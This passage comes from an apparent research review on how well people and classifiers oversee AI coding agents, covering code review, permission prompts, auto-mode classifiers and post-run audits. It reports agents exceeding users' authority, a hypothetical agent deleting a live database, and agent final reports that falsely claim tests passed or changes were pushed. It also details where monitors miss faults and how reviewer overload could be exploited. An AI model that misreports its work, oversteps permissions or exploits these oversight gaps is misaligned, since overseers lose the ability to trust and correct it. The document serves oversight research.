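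Smart Bear's totals suggest that very large changes made up much of the data. The 2,500 reviews covered 3.2 million lines. At the recommended maximum of 400 lines each, they would have covered only one million, so at least 2.2 million lines must have been in reviews above that maximum. Some of these large changes may have been ordinary work that reviewers rushed, and others may have been bulk edits or imported files with few defects to find.

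The advice on speed has a similar weakness. Reviewers read simple code quickly and find few defects in it because it contains few. They also slow down when they find a defect, since they have to understand it and write it up. Either pattern would make slow reviews look more productive even if slowing down did not help reviewers find defects.

Mäntylä and Lassenius, in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified 388 defects from nine industrial reviews and 371 from 23 student reviews. Three-quarters of them were problems such as confusing structure, which make code harder to understand or change but don't affect what the software visibly does. If Cisco's reviewers reported a similar mixture, the Cisco study's curves mostly describe how often reviewers report readability problems, and they may not apply to an auditor checking whether an agent deleted a database.

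Smart Bear also had a commercial interest in the advice, because its product was designed for frequent small reviews. The advice was a reasonable guess, and a later experiment supports the part about size, but the evidence for the precise limits of 400 lines and 90 minutes is much weaker than their popularity suggests.

### Experiments with known defects

In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (2019), Baum and colleagues asked 50 people, most of them professional developers, to review one small change and two larger ones from an open-source program. The researchers had put the defects in themselves, and reviewers found a larger share of them in the small change. This is better evidence for keeping reviews small than the Cisco data, because the researchers knew which defects were there.

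Baum and colleagues also tested each participant's working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. Those with more of it were better at finding delocalised defects, which a reader can recognise only by combining information from separate places in the code. Working memory made little difference for other defects. The fault in the billing run is delocalised, since it is split between steps 61 and 140. The association with working memory was moderate, and a correlation can't establish that memory was the cause. The result does suggest that reviewers will differ most in how well they find the faults most particular to long trajectories.

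The same experiment compared different orderings of the parts of a change, but was inconclusive about whether order affects how efficiently people review. A larger experiment, *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022), found clearer results. Popular review tools list files alphabetically, and most reviewers begin at the top. The researchers recruited 106 people, 72 of them working software developers, to review a change of five short files. The first and last files each contained a bug, and the researchers swapped these two files for about half of the participants. In one bug, a discount rule left out customers at membership level 2. In the other, a missing "break" statement made the program calculate the British shipping charge and then double it.

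| Bug | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rule | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |
| Both combined | 60 of 106 (57%) | 42 of 106 (40%) |

Fregnan and colleagues report that the odds of finding the discount bug (the number of participants who found it divided by the number who didn't) were 64% lower when its file came last. The detection rate fell less sharply, from 61% to 36%. For the missing break, the difference was only 9 points and could easily be chance. The groups were too small to distinguish that gap from the 25-point gap for the discount bug, so the results don't show that position matters for one kind of bug and not the other. Since every participant had one bug at each end, the combined row may be the fairest summary. Among the 50 people who found exactly one bug, 34 found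 the one in the first file and 16 found the one in the last.

Participants kept the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1, which looks like the early quitting that occurs in searches for rare targets. They might also have had less memory to spare by the end, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations. About three-quarters said afterwards that the position of the bugs had made no difference to them, so most seem not to have noticed the effect. An auditor's sense of having read a trajectory evenly is probably unreliable too.

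The five files totalled at most 315 lines, well within Smart Bear's limit, and participants could take as long as they liked. Yet they found only 102 of a possible 212 bugs, or 48%, and 30 of the 106 participants found neither of their two bugs. The participants were volunteers reading unfamiliar code with nothing at stake beyond a small donation to charity. Developers reviewing their own team's product may well do better, but 48% is far below the promised 70% to 90%.

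Reviewers' comments in real projects show a matching pattern. Fregnan and colleagues collected 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects, of which 26,685 had at least one comment from a person. Files further down the list drew fewer comments, even after the researchers allowed for the number of lines changed, the number of commenters and whether the file was a test. The correlation between position and comments was modest, about −0.2. As *Does Order Matter?* (2026) points out, review activity is not the same as review effectiveness, so the comment counts can't replace the experiment.

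Fregnan and colleagues changed the order of the material within a single case, whereas the English breast-screening trial, in which reading order made no difference, changed the order in which readers saw different women. The two results are therefore compatible. An agent trajectory is also a single case, and a very long one, so a reviewer may start each trajectory fresh and still tire before the end.

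Small changes were already common at Google by the time of these experiments. In *Modern Code Review: A Case Study at Google* (2018), Sadowski and colleagues found that the median change, among about nine million reviewed, altered 24 lines. Half of all changes got through review in under four hours. The study didn't measure how many defects reviewers missed, and it describes a period when people wrote the code and had reason to submit it in small pieces to keep their colleagues' goodwill. The nearest equivalent for agents is to give them smaller tasks. Pan and colleagues interviewed development teams that did this by keeping runs short.

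### When agents write the code

Coding agents have since changed how much code arrives for review. The best evidence comes from two Harvard economists, Chen and Stratton (2026). *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* uses records of code submissions, reviews, calendars and tasks logged in Jira, supplied by Jellyfish, a company that helps firms track their engineers' activity. Firms adopted AI agents at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare those that had adopted them with those that hadn't yet. The method assumes that both groups would have changed in similar ways without the agents. They defend this by arguing that the time a firm takes over security checks, legal approval and pilot projects has little to do with how fast it is growing.

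They revised the paper in November 2026 with five more months of data. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarises the new version, which covers 720,542 engineers. The estimated effects of adopting agents grew between the two versions:

| | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Data end in | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
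| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Jira tasks completed | No significant change | +13.7%, borderline significant |

In both versions, firms wrote far more code but finished only a little more work. The size of the gap differs between the versions. In August, Chen and Stratton ruled out a rise of more than 12% in completed tasks, but the November estimate is above that.

They attribute much of the gap to review. In the November figures, the time from submitting a pull request to approval rose by 56.1%. Pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer to start, and the review took 58.5% longer. Reviewers left 38.6% more comments on each pull request. In the August version, they also sent a larger share back for revision. In Chen and Stratton's model, this pattern arises because agents affect the quality of drafts as well as the quantity.

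Chen and Stratton estimate that the labour firms put into review rose by 43.4%. The number of pull requests rose by 35.7%, so each one got only about 6% more labour. Each was also about 6% longer, going by the growth in lines of code, so labour per line barely changed. These calculations are rough because every estimate has its own margin of error. But if reviewers had spent 58.5% more working time on each pull request, total review labour would have more than doubled. Much of the extra time was probably spent waiting, for instance for the author to make corrections. Woodruff had expected overloaded reviewers to start approving code without reading it. These results changed his view, and he writes that the typical firm "responds by reading harder", but the estimates support a weaker claim.

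So reviewers at these firms don't seem to have given up, but it isn't clear that they are reading more closely. They may be writing more comments because there is more to object to.

The effect on quality is less clear. The number of bug reports per developer didn't change significantly after firms adopted agents. If agents introduce more faults and the same number escape, reviewers must be catching a larger share. For example, if reviewers used to catch 60 of 100 faults each month and now catch 100 of 140, 40 still escape, but the detection rate has risen from 60% to 71%. However, nobody counted the faults that reached review. Agents might equally have introduced more untidy code but no more faults than people did, in which case the detection rate may not have changed. Woodruff adds that Jira bug reports are a poor measure of serious failures, on which the study has no data, and that firms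 that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most.

Some of the slowdown may also come from deliberate policy. One engineer interviewed by Chen and Stratton said that after AI-generated code caused outages, the company required a senior colleague to approve all such code. Such a rule lengthens the review queue regardless of the code's quality.

### Why the queue grows so fast

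It may seem odd that about a third more pull requests could make each one take more than half as long again. Queues behave like this when the people serving them are already busy. In a simple textbook model, where changes arrive at random and those sent back rejoin the queue, the average time a change spends in review is

T = 1 / (μ(1 − r) − λ)

Here λ is the number of new changes per day, μ is the number of reviews the team can do per day, and r is the share of reviews that send the change back to its author. A team that can do ten reviews a day and receives eight new changes takes an average of half a day to finish each change if it sends none back. If it sends back 15%, the average rises to two days, not counting the time authors spend on corrections. At 20%, the denominator reaches zero and the backlog grows without end, even though no more new changes are arriving than before.

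*Queue & AI* (2026) models the same problem more fully. In the model, AI produces drafts with little effort and people review them imperfectly, so some errors get through and come back later as extra work. AI also shortens the average job but makes very long jobs more common, and one very long job can delay everything behind it. An audit team's problem is slightly different, because an agent doesn't usually have to wait for the audit before it continues. Unread trajectories accumulate instead, and the team can clear the backlog by reading faster or skipping some.

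Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar loss between writing and release in separate data, with large gains in code shrinking by the time software reached users. They attribute this to human bottlenecks and estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25. Roughly, if AI work becomes 10% cheaper relative to human work, firms shift the mix towards AI by only about 2.5%, so the two are closer to complements than substitutes. The estimate covers all human work leading up to a release, so it doesn't show how much of the delay comes from review.

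Hiring more reviewers adds capacity slowly, because they need time to learn the code. In Chen and Stratton's data, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews, and Woodruff argues that the need for this familiarity limits how much a firm can review. Auditing trajectories is harder in one respect, because even an auditor who knows the codebase well is unfamiliar with each new run.

Firms have a strong incentive to loosen review instead. Chen and Stratton simulated the next five years and found that software output would rise by 57.8% by 2031 if review continued at its present pace, and by 341.4% if it sped up as much as coding. Woodruff worries that managers will respond by raising the threshold for automatic approval or setting targets for approval times, either of which would look like a real improvement on a dashboard.

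### What developers say about it

The *LeadDev AI Code Review Report 2026* surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, of whom 325 finished the questionnaire. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and benefits from that answer. Still, the result fits the Jellyfish data, which measured behaviour rather than opinion.

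The two sources agree less well on the size of changes. In the survey, 67% of respondents said pull requests had grown, whereas the Jellyfish estimates imply an average increase of only about 6%. Respondents may be remembering the worst cases, or may work at firms unlike Jellyfish's customers.

Respondents' accounts of their own reading are more useful for the question of missed defects. Although 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code, 58% said they understood the intent of a change but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones. Respondents may well be misjudging their own understanding, as Fregnan's participants misjudged themselves when they denied that file order had affected them. Most of their employers lack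 the data to correct them, since only 22% of respondents said their organisation tracked defects that escaped into production, and 24% said it tracked no measure of code review at all.

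## What happens when people approve an agent's actions one at a time?

An approval prompt interrupts someone in the middle of other work, whereas a code reviewer judges a finished change and can take their time. Approval fatigue appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic published a controlled experiment in August 2026 to support its switch to auto mode, in which a classifier takes over most approvals. The experiment tested whether people catch dangerous commands in permission prompts. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether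 the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The company also reports how often one side stopped a command that the other allowed, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
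| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little even as a backup to auto mode. They stopped six of the 116 commands it allowed, compared with about 16 expected from their overall rate. Some commands were probably harder for both the testers and auto mode to recognise.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This decline matters for long runs such as the billing run, where the deletion at step 140 could easily come after the fiftieth prompt.

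But the decline explains only about 4% of the misses, because testers were already missing most of the commands before they had time to tire. If they had kept refusing 17% throughout, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143, and roughly 874 of the 910 misses would still have happened.

Some testers may have already had the habit of approving prompts after clicking through thousands of harmless ones at work. In that case, approval fatigue builds up over months, and a one-session experiment can't show the build-up. The testers were also busy with a coding task, and only one of the many prompts was dangerous. Earlier research on complacency and rare targets would predict poor detection under those conditions from the start.

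### How far to trust those figures

The testers were not working in their own codebases, so a bad command could not harm their own work. A developer with real files at risk might check commands more carefully. But people also tend to take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. The testers' expertise is uncertain because the company's text calls them professional testers, while Anthropic's chart calls them paid developers.

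The fall in detection from 17% to 5% may reflect which testers reached the later prompts rather than fatigue. Those who reached a fiftieth prompt may, for instance, have clicked faster than those who met the dangerous command early. Suppose 70% of testers are careful and catch 22% of dangerous commands, while the other 30% are hasty and catch 5%. Early in the session, the whole group catches about 17%. If only the hasty testers get past 50 prompts, the detection rate drops to 5% even though nobody's attention has changed. Randomly assigning testers to an early or late dangerous prompt wouldn't entirely solve this if some never reached the late one.

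Anthropic was also justifying a product change, and auto mode exists to block clearly dangerous commands like these. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers, so readers can't calculate their d′. Still, the gap between 800 commands and six is too large for these doubts to reverse. The result is good evidence that ordinary clicking stops few dangerous commands, and weaker evidence about how quickly people tire.

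The company's comparison of real sessions supports the same conclusion, but less convincingly. It covered sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had flagged. Using a language model as the grader, it found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, and those doing riskier work may have preferred to approve each action themselves.

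### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. The August article gives a figure of 97%. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed before starting work. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people approve individual actions by reflex.

They may well do so, but the approval rate can't prove it. If p is the share of prompted actions that are faulty, s the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

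share refused = p × s + (1 − p) × F

The approval rate alone doesn't show how good a reviewer is. A perfect reviewer approves 97% of an agent's actions if 3% are faulty. A poor reviewer would also approve 97% if 0.5% were faulty and they caught 13.6% of those but wrongly refused 2.9% of the sound actions.

An automated reviewer, which doesn't get tired, can also approve nearly every request. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that decides on requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In one illustration from internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work without asking. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person. The automated reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. Yet it denied 90.3% of the artificial test cases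 in which an agent overstepped its instructions, so a reviewer can approve 99% of requests and still catch most faults.

The rejected plans are also ambiguous. A user can dislike a plan because it is clumsy, too ambitious or not what they had in mind, but they have little to object to in a request to run the tests. The rise from 93% to 97% does not show that attention got worse, because Claude's models and the set of actions that still triggered prompts changed in the meantime.

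Many users avoid approval prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

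Some automatic approval is a reasonable change of method. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. They seem to let the agent run and step in when it goes wrong, which works only if they are watching and can recognize when that happens.

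For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. Based on the results, they warn toolmakers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference. Someone who approves the same command forty times may want it to run every time, or may have stopped reading it before approving.

### What the prompt leaves out

People can also miss a fault because the approval prompt doesn't show it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval systems, found that most prompts in real products show a raw command on one line. For the billing run's cleanup script, that line would be the script's name.

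An action can look acceptable on its own but violate a user's instructions because of what the agent did earlier. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one of their scenarios, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know where the file came from.

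Eighty unpaid volunteers each saw one of four versions of an approval prompt and made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe actions. With a conventional prompt, participants approved 55% of the unsafe actions. Adding the exact details of the action cut this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier events cut it to 32.5%. The fourth version used the same facts as the log but summarized what the action would do, such as sending the auditor a file built from raw rows, and participants approved 24.2% of the unsafe actions. This last improvement is uncertain because the estimated effect of the summary compared with the log ranges from 20 points better to 4 points worse.

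The approval rate for safe actions fell only from 91.7% to 85.8% across the four versions. Calculated from the pooled rates, d′ rises from about 1.3 with the conventional prompt to 1.8 with the summary. So the better prompts helped people tell safe actions from unsafe ones and also made them more willing to refuse. People made only 12 decisions in about 20 minutes, so fatigue can't explain much of the difference. The extra information slowed decisions, from a median of 16 seconds with the conventional prompt to 39 with the log.

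People don't always use the evidence they are shown. In a browser game described in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands across 40,000 plays*, players approved or denied a coding agent's commands under time pressure. The threat they missed most often was "npm run analyze", which runs a script stored in the project. The history just above the prompt showed that this script sent data to an outside server, but 64.7% of players approved the command.

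*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 adults from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. Those who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. Results varied widely by action. In this group, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let the assistant post publicly that they were travelling. Some of the approvals counted as misses probably reflect disagreement about whether a helpful extra is a fault.

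The four studies found very different detection rates:

| Study | Participants | Share of prompts that were faulty | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Paid testers busy with a coding task | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | Unpaid volunteers | 50% | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | Paid adults from outside software | 39% | 59.6% |
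| scalex.dev | Players of a game about threats | About 34% | About 66% |

Detection rates were by far the lowest where faults were rare and people had something else to do. The studies also differ in participants and difficulty, so we can't tell the cause from the table. Players in the game missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, so many people can apparently recognise such a command when they expect one. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, missed 86.4% of commands that the company calls clearly dangerous.

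### What auto mode misses

Auto mode allows some actions without checking them, including file reads and edits inside the project. A classifier checks the rest, such as shell commands and web requests, in two stages. A fast filter allows or blocks each action, leaning towards blocking, and a slower stage reasons through whatever the filter blocked. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls. The agent's explanations are also withheld because they might lead the classifier to a bad decision.

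In the billing run, this would give it half the evidence. It would have the edit at step 61 that pointed the settings at the live database, but not the script's 34 lines, which appeared in a result at step 139.

In tests reported in Anthropic's March article, the two stages together blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees. They missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Those cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude any overreach that nobody noticed.

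In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. "Clean up the PR", for example, doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite a project's shared history.

Independent tests on vaguer requests found much higher miss rates. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code tasks where the user's aim was clear but the permitted targets were not. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had permitted. More than a third of the actions that changed something were file edits, which never reached the classifier. Among the actions it did examine, the classifier missed 70.3% of those that overreached and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from the 17% figure to the different workload.

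*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) suggests why these tasks were so hard. The researchers tested the automated checkers in three coding agents on similar tasks. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 actions that exceeded the user's authority. Across the three agents, 132 of the 143 such actions broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete old experiment files without saying that it should delete only their own. When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests and resubmitted the same actions, the miss rate of Claude Code's checker fell from 67% to 8%.

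A person approving each action could have an advantage here, since users generally know whose files they meant. But neither study tested human reviewers on these actions, and the approval prompt would also have to make clear whose files the command would delete.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, despite its testers' results. The advice makes sense if careful users read the prompts that typical users click through. Whether a person can stay careful depends partly on how many prompts they get.

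### A reviewer with limited capacity

If every question uses up some attention, an agent that asks about everything could be less safe than one that asks selectively. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, builds a simple model of this trade-off. An automated guard gives each action a risk score, lets the low-scoring ones run and escalates the others, which means sending them to a person. The chance that this person judges a dangerous action correctly is

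r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of actions escalated so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. Up to C, the reviewer makes no mistakes. Each action beyond C lowers reliability by two percentage points, until it reaches a floor of 20% after 40 more actions. With C = 25, the reviewer is certain to catch a dangerous action in 25th place, but has a 60% chance of catching one in 45th place and a 20% chance of catching any from the 65th onwards.

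Dangerous actions can get through in two ways. The guard may let them run unseen, or it may escalate them to someone who is too tired to notice. Escalating more reduces the first kind of failure and increases the second. Turan ran the model on 125 agent actions, 83 of them dangerous, and looked for the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous ones through:

| Reviewer capacity (C) | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that pass at that rate | Dangerous actions that pass if the guard escalates everything |
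|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At C = 25, escalating everything lets through about 47 of the 83 dangerous actions, and the best policy about 35.

Adding one question at the start of a long queue moves every later action back one place. The reviewer becomes two percentage points less reliable on each of the 40 actions on the sloping part of the curve, for a total loss of 80 points. If half of those actions are dangerous, the reviewer will catch 0.4 fewer of them on average. The extra question is therefore worth asking only if the action it covers has more than a 40% chance of being dangerous.

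Asking a reviewer to approve an action is worthwhile only if the action's risk is greater than the average risk of actions reviewed while reliability is falling, multiplied by (1 − lowest reliability / starting reliability). In Turan's model that factor is 0.8. If the fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers were entirely due to fatigue, it would be about 0.7. So the case for skipping questions about low-risk actions can be nearly as strong for poor reviewers as for excellent ones, though poor reviewers will catch far fewer faults under any policy.

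The fatigue curve is an assumption, and the results come from a simulation with no human reviewers. If reliability falls steeply enough as load rises, a best rate below 100% follows almost automatically. Turan acknowledges this and presents the model as a reason to run a human study. One author labelled all 125 actions and chose many of them because they were hard. Two-thirds of the actions were dangerous, a far higher share than on an ordinary working day. The assumption of a perfect fresh reviewer also conflicts with the 17% that Anthropic's testers managed early on. Turan adds that an attacker could exploit the same weakness by overloading a reviewer with harmless requests.

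Yan's experiment is a limited test of whether people review more carefully when they are prompted less often. In a second group, a language model handled eight of the harmless actions, which cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10 but left all seven faulty actions for participants to review. This group blocked 53.9% of the faulty actions, slightly less than the 59.6% blocked by the first group, which decided on every action. A third group set rules in advance and received about 11 prompts each, but the share of faulty actions it blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than the first group's. Participants in the third group mostly chose to be asked each time, then approved two-thirds of the faulty actions they were asked about.

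Eighteen prompts may be too few to exhaust anyone, so these results don't contradict Turan's model. But they suggest that cutting the number of prompts won't help much when people miss faults for other reasons.

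## How well do people find faults in an agent's completed work?

People who check an agent's work after the run have more time than those facing an approval prompt, but in experiments published in 2026 they missed between a third and three-fifths of the faults. In most of these experiments, people judged whether a final answer or a piece of code was right, which is something between product review and audit.

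### About half of the faults

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three Microsoft Research studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants supervised three tasks at once. The person and the agent together failed to get the right result in one of nine attempts to order a Hawaiian pizza, five of ten attempts to list a cooking site's tuna appetisers, and ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes.

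Those figures depend on both how often the agent goes wrong and how often the person fails to correct it, so they aren't miss rates. The aquarium task gives limited evidence about how people handle the agent's errors. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six people noticed, but none of them got to the correct total.

The third study measured detection directly. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong, and spent about four minutes on each. They used Magentic-UI's ordinary display for four answers and a redesigned one for the other four. Accuracy was 73% with the ordinary display and 77% with the redesigned one. The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The difference in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers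 that participants rejected when using the ordinary display.

Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) ran a similar experiment in *HANSEL*, with 14 participants and eight web tasks, and again half the answers were wrong. Participants had to supply the right answer, which is harder than noticing that an answer is wrong.

Dissanayake and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment on code. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python had a coding agent write six short functions from written requirements. Two functions were correct, two had a visible failure that made the supplied checks fail, and two had a silent defect that broke a requirement but passed the checks. Participants couldn't hand in a function until the checks passed, so only the silent defects tested whether they would look for faults unprompted. They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects and recognised another four but didn't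 manage to repair them, a detection rate of about 45%.

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers on assertions, lines of code that state what should be true at some point in a program. The programmers did no better than chance at judging the incorrect ones.

| Study | Faulty items judged correctly | Sound items judged correctly |
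|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | 26 of 48 (54%) | 46 of 48 (96%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 36 of 56 (64%) | 52 of 56 (93%) |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, silent defects | 28 of 71 (39%) | Not reported |
| Kaufman and Murali | 49% | 74% |

Participants in the Microsoft study seem to have been too ready to accept answers, as well as poor at telling right ones from wrong ones. They caught 54% of the wrong answers and rejected 4% of the right ones, which gives a d′ (a measure of how well people tell the two apart) of about 1.8. With the same d′, they could have caught about 82% of the wrong answers if they had been willing to reject 18% of the right ones. Kaufman and Murali's programmers had more trouble making the distinction, with a d′ of only about 0.6 if each of their judgements was a plain yes or no.

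People could easily miss more faults in real audits than in the two web experiments. Half of the answers in those experiments were wrong, and people miss more faults when faults are rare. Participants also knew that their job was to judge the answers. Many opened a browser and redid the task themselves, which works for checking the price of an aquarium ticket, but an auditor can't rerun a deletion to see what it removed.

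### Full detail or a summary

Participants in the first Microsoft study complained that the agent's record was long and repetitive, and that it was hard to pick up again after looking away. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews in July and August 2025 with 17 developers who use coding agents. Some said that they had to review everything again after each correction, because the agent might have changed other things along the way.

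Most of a record is irrelevant to whether the answer is right. Zhang and colleagues labelled every step in 96 web trajectories and found that only three steps in an average run of twelve were needed to trace or verify the answer. A display limited to those three would be much quicker to read. But the labels cover only evidence for the answer, so if the billing agent had deleted some invoices along the way and not used the result, that step would have counted as irrelevant.

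The usual summary is the message that the agent writes when it finishes. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared these messages with the logs of 5,115 real coding sessions and found that they referred to about one action in eleven. This figure makes the reports look worse than they are, because the researchers matched each claim to at most one action. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims, so a typical report could not have covered more than about 7%. They also used only the last message of each session, which may describe only the user's last request. Individual examples are more worrying than the average. In one report, the agent said that all tests passed when it had only searched the test files and never run them. In another, the agent said that it had sent its changes to the shared copy of the code,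 but the log contained no such action.

In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three ways to summarise a run. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation design gave the answer with a short justification, in which each phrase linked to a screenshot. The specification listed the requirements for the answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, then the agent's assumptions, such as that the family wanted no guest passes. The full record was available alongside each summary.

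| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

The specification did best, but its lead over the flowchart was only six wrong answers out of 23. Each design also had its own set of tasks, so the specification's may have had errors that were easier to find. Participants could also answer that they had too little information, and the first author decided afterwards which tasks that was a correct answer for. Some disliked the specification because it separated the result from the story of the run, and they went back to the full record more often when using it.

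The redesigned display in the third study therefore let people click a requirement in the specification to see the relevant step in the full record. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report its effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When people correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one (g = −0.65). Accuracy barely changed (g = 0.18). When people missed an error, they were more confident with the new display, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 (g = 0.85).

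A study with twelve participants can't settle much. The confidence interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, which covers anything from a moderate loss to a large gain. The interval for speed is consistent with no effect, and the interval for participants' confidence starts at 0.01. These last two intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat several judgements by the same person as if they came from different people. Studies this small are good for learning how people go wrong but poor for measuring how often they do.

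The pattern reappeared in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, which makes it more believable. Their tool, HANSEL, picks out the web pages that support an answer and lets people interact with them. It cut the average time for a correct response from 168 seconds to 130 and raised confidence from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7. Participants corrected 19 of 28 wrong answers with it and 17 of 28 without it. Together, the two new displays helped people deal with only two more wrong answers out of 52.

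Other displays have produced larger gains, but on tests that told people what to look for. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) reports that a visual display of coding runs raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions about them from 76% to 95% and more than halved the response time. In *AgentGUI* (2026), accuracy in finding key information rose from 80% to 93% among eight participants. Someone asked which step caused an error already knows that there is one, which an auditor usually has to discover first.

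### A sensible process with a wrong answer

Participants in the second Microsoft study most often said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". The flowchart, which emphasized process the most, had the lowest detection rate. A flowchart can show that the agent opened the price list and compared the options, as a careful person would, without showing that it read the wrong row.

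Evidence can also give reviewers misplaced confidence. Some participants trusted an answer because each requirement came with a screenshot, though they hadn't looked at all the screenshots. In the third study, the display put a green tick beside every requirement the agent claimed to have met, even if the claim was false. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks contributed to participants' misplaced confidence.

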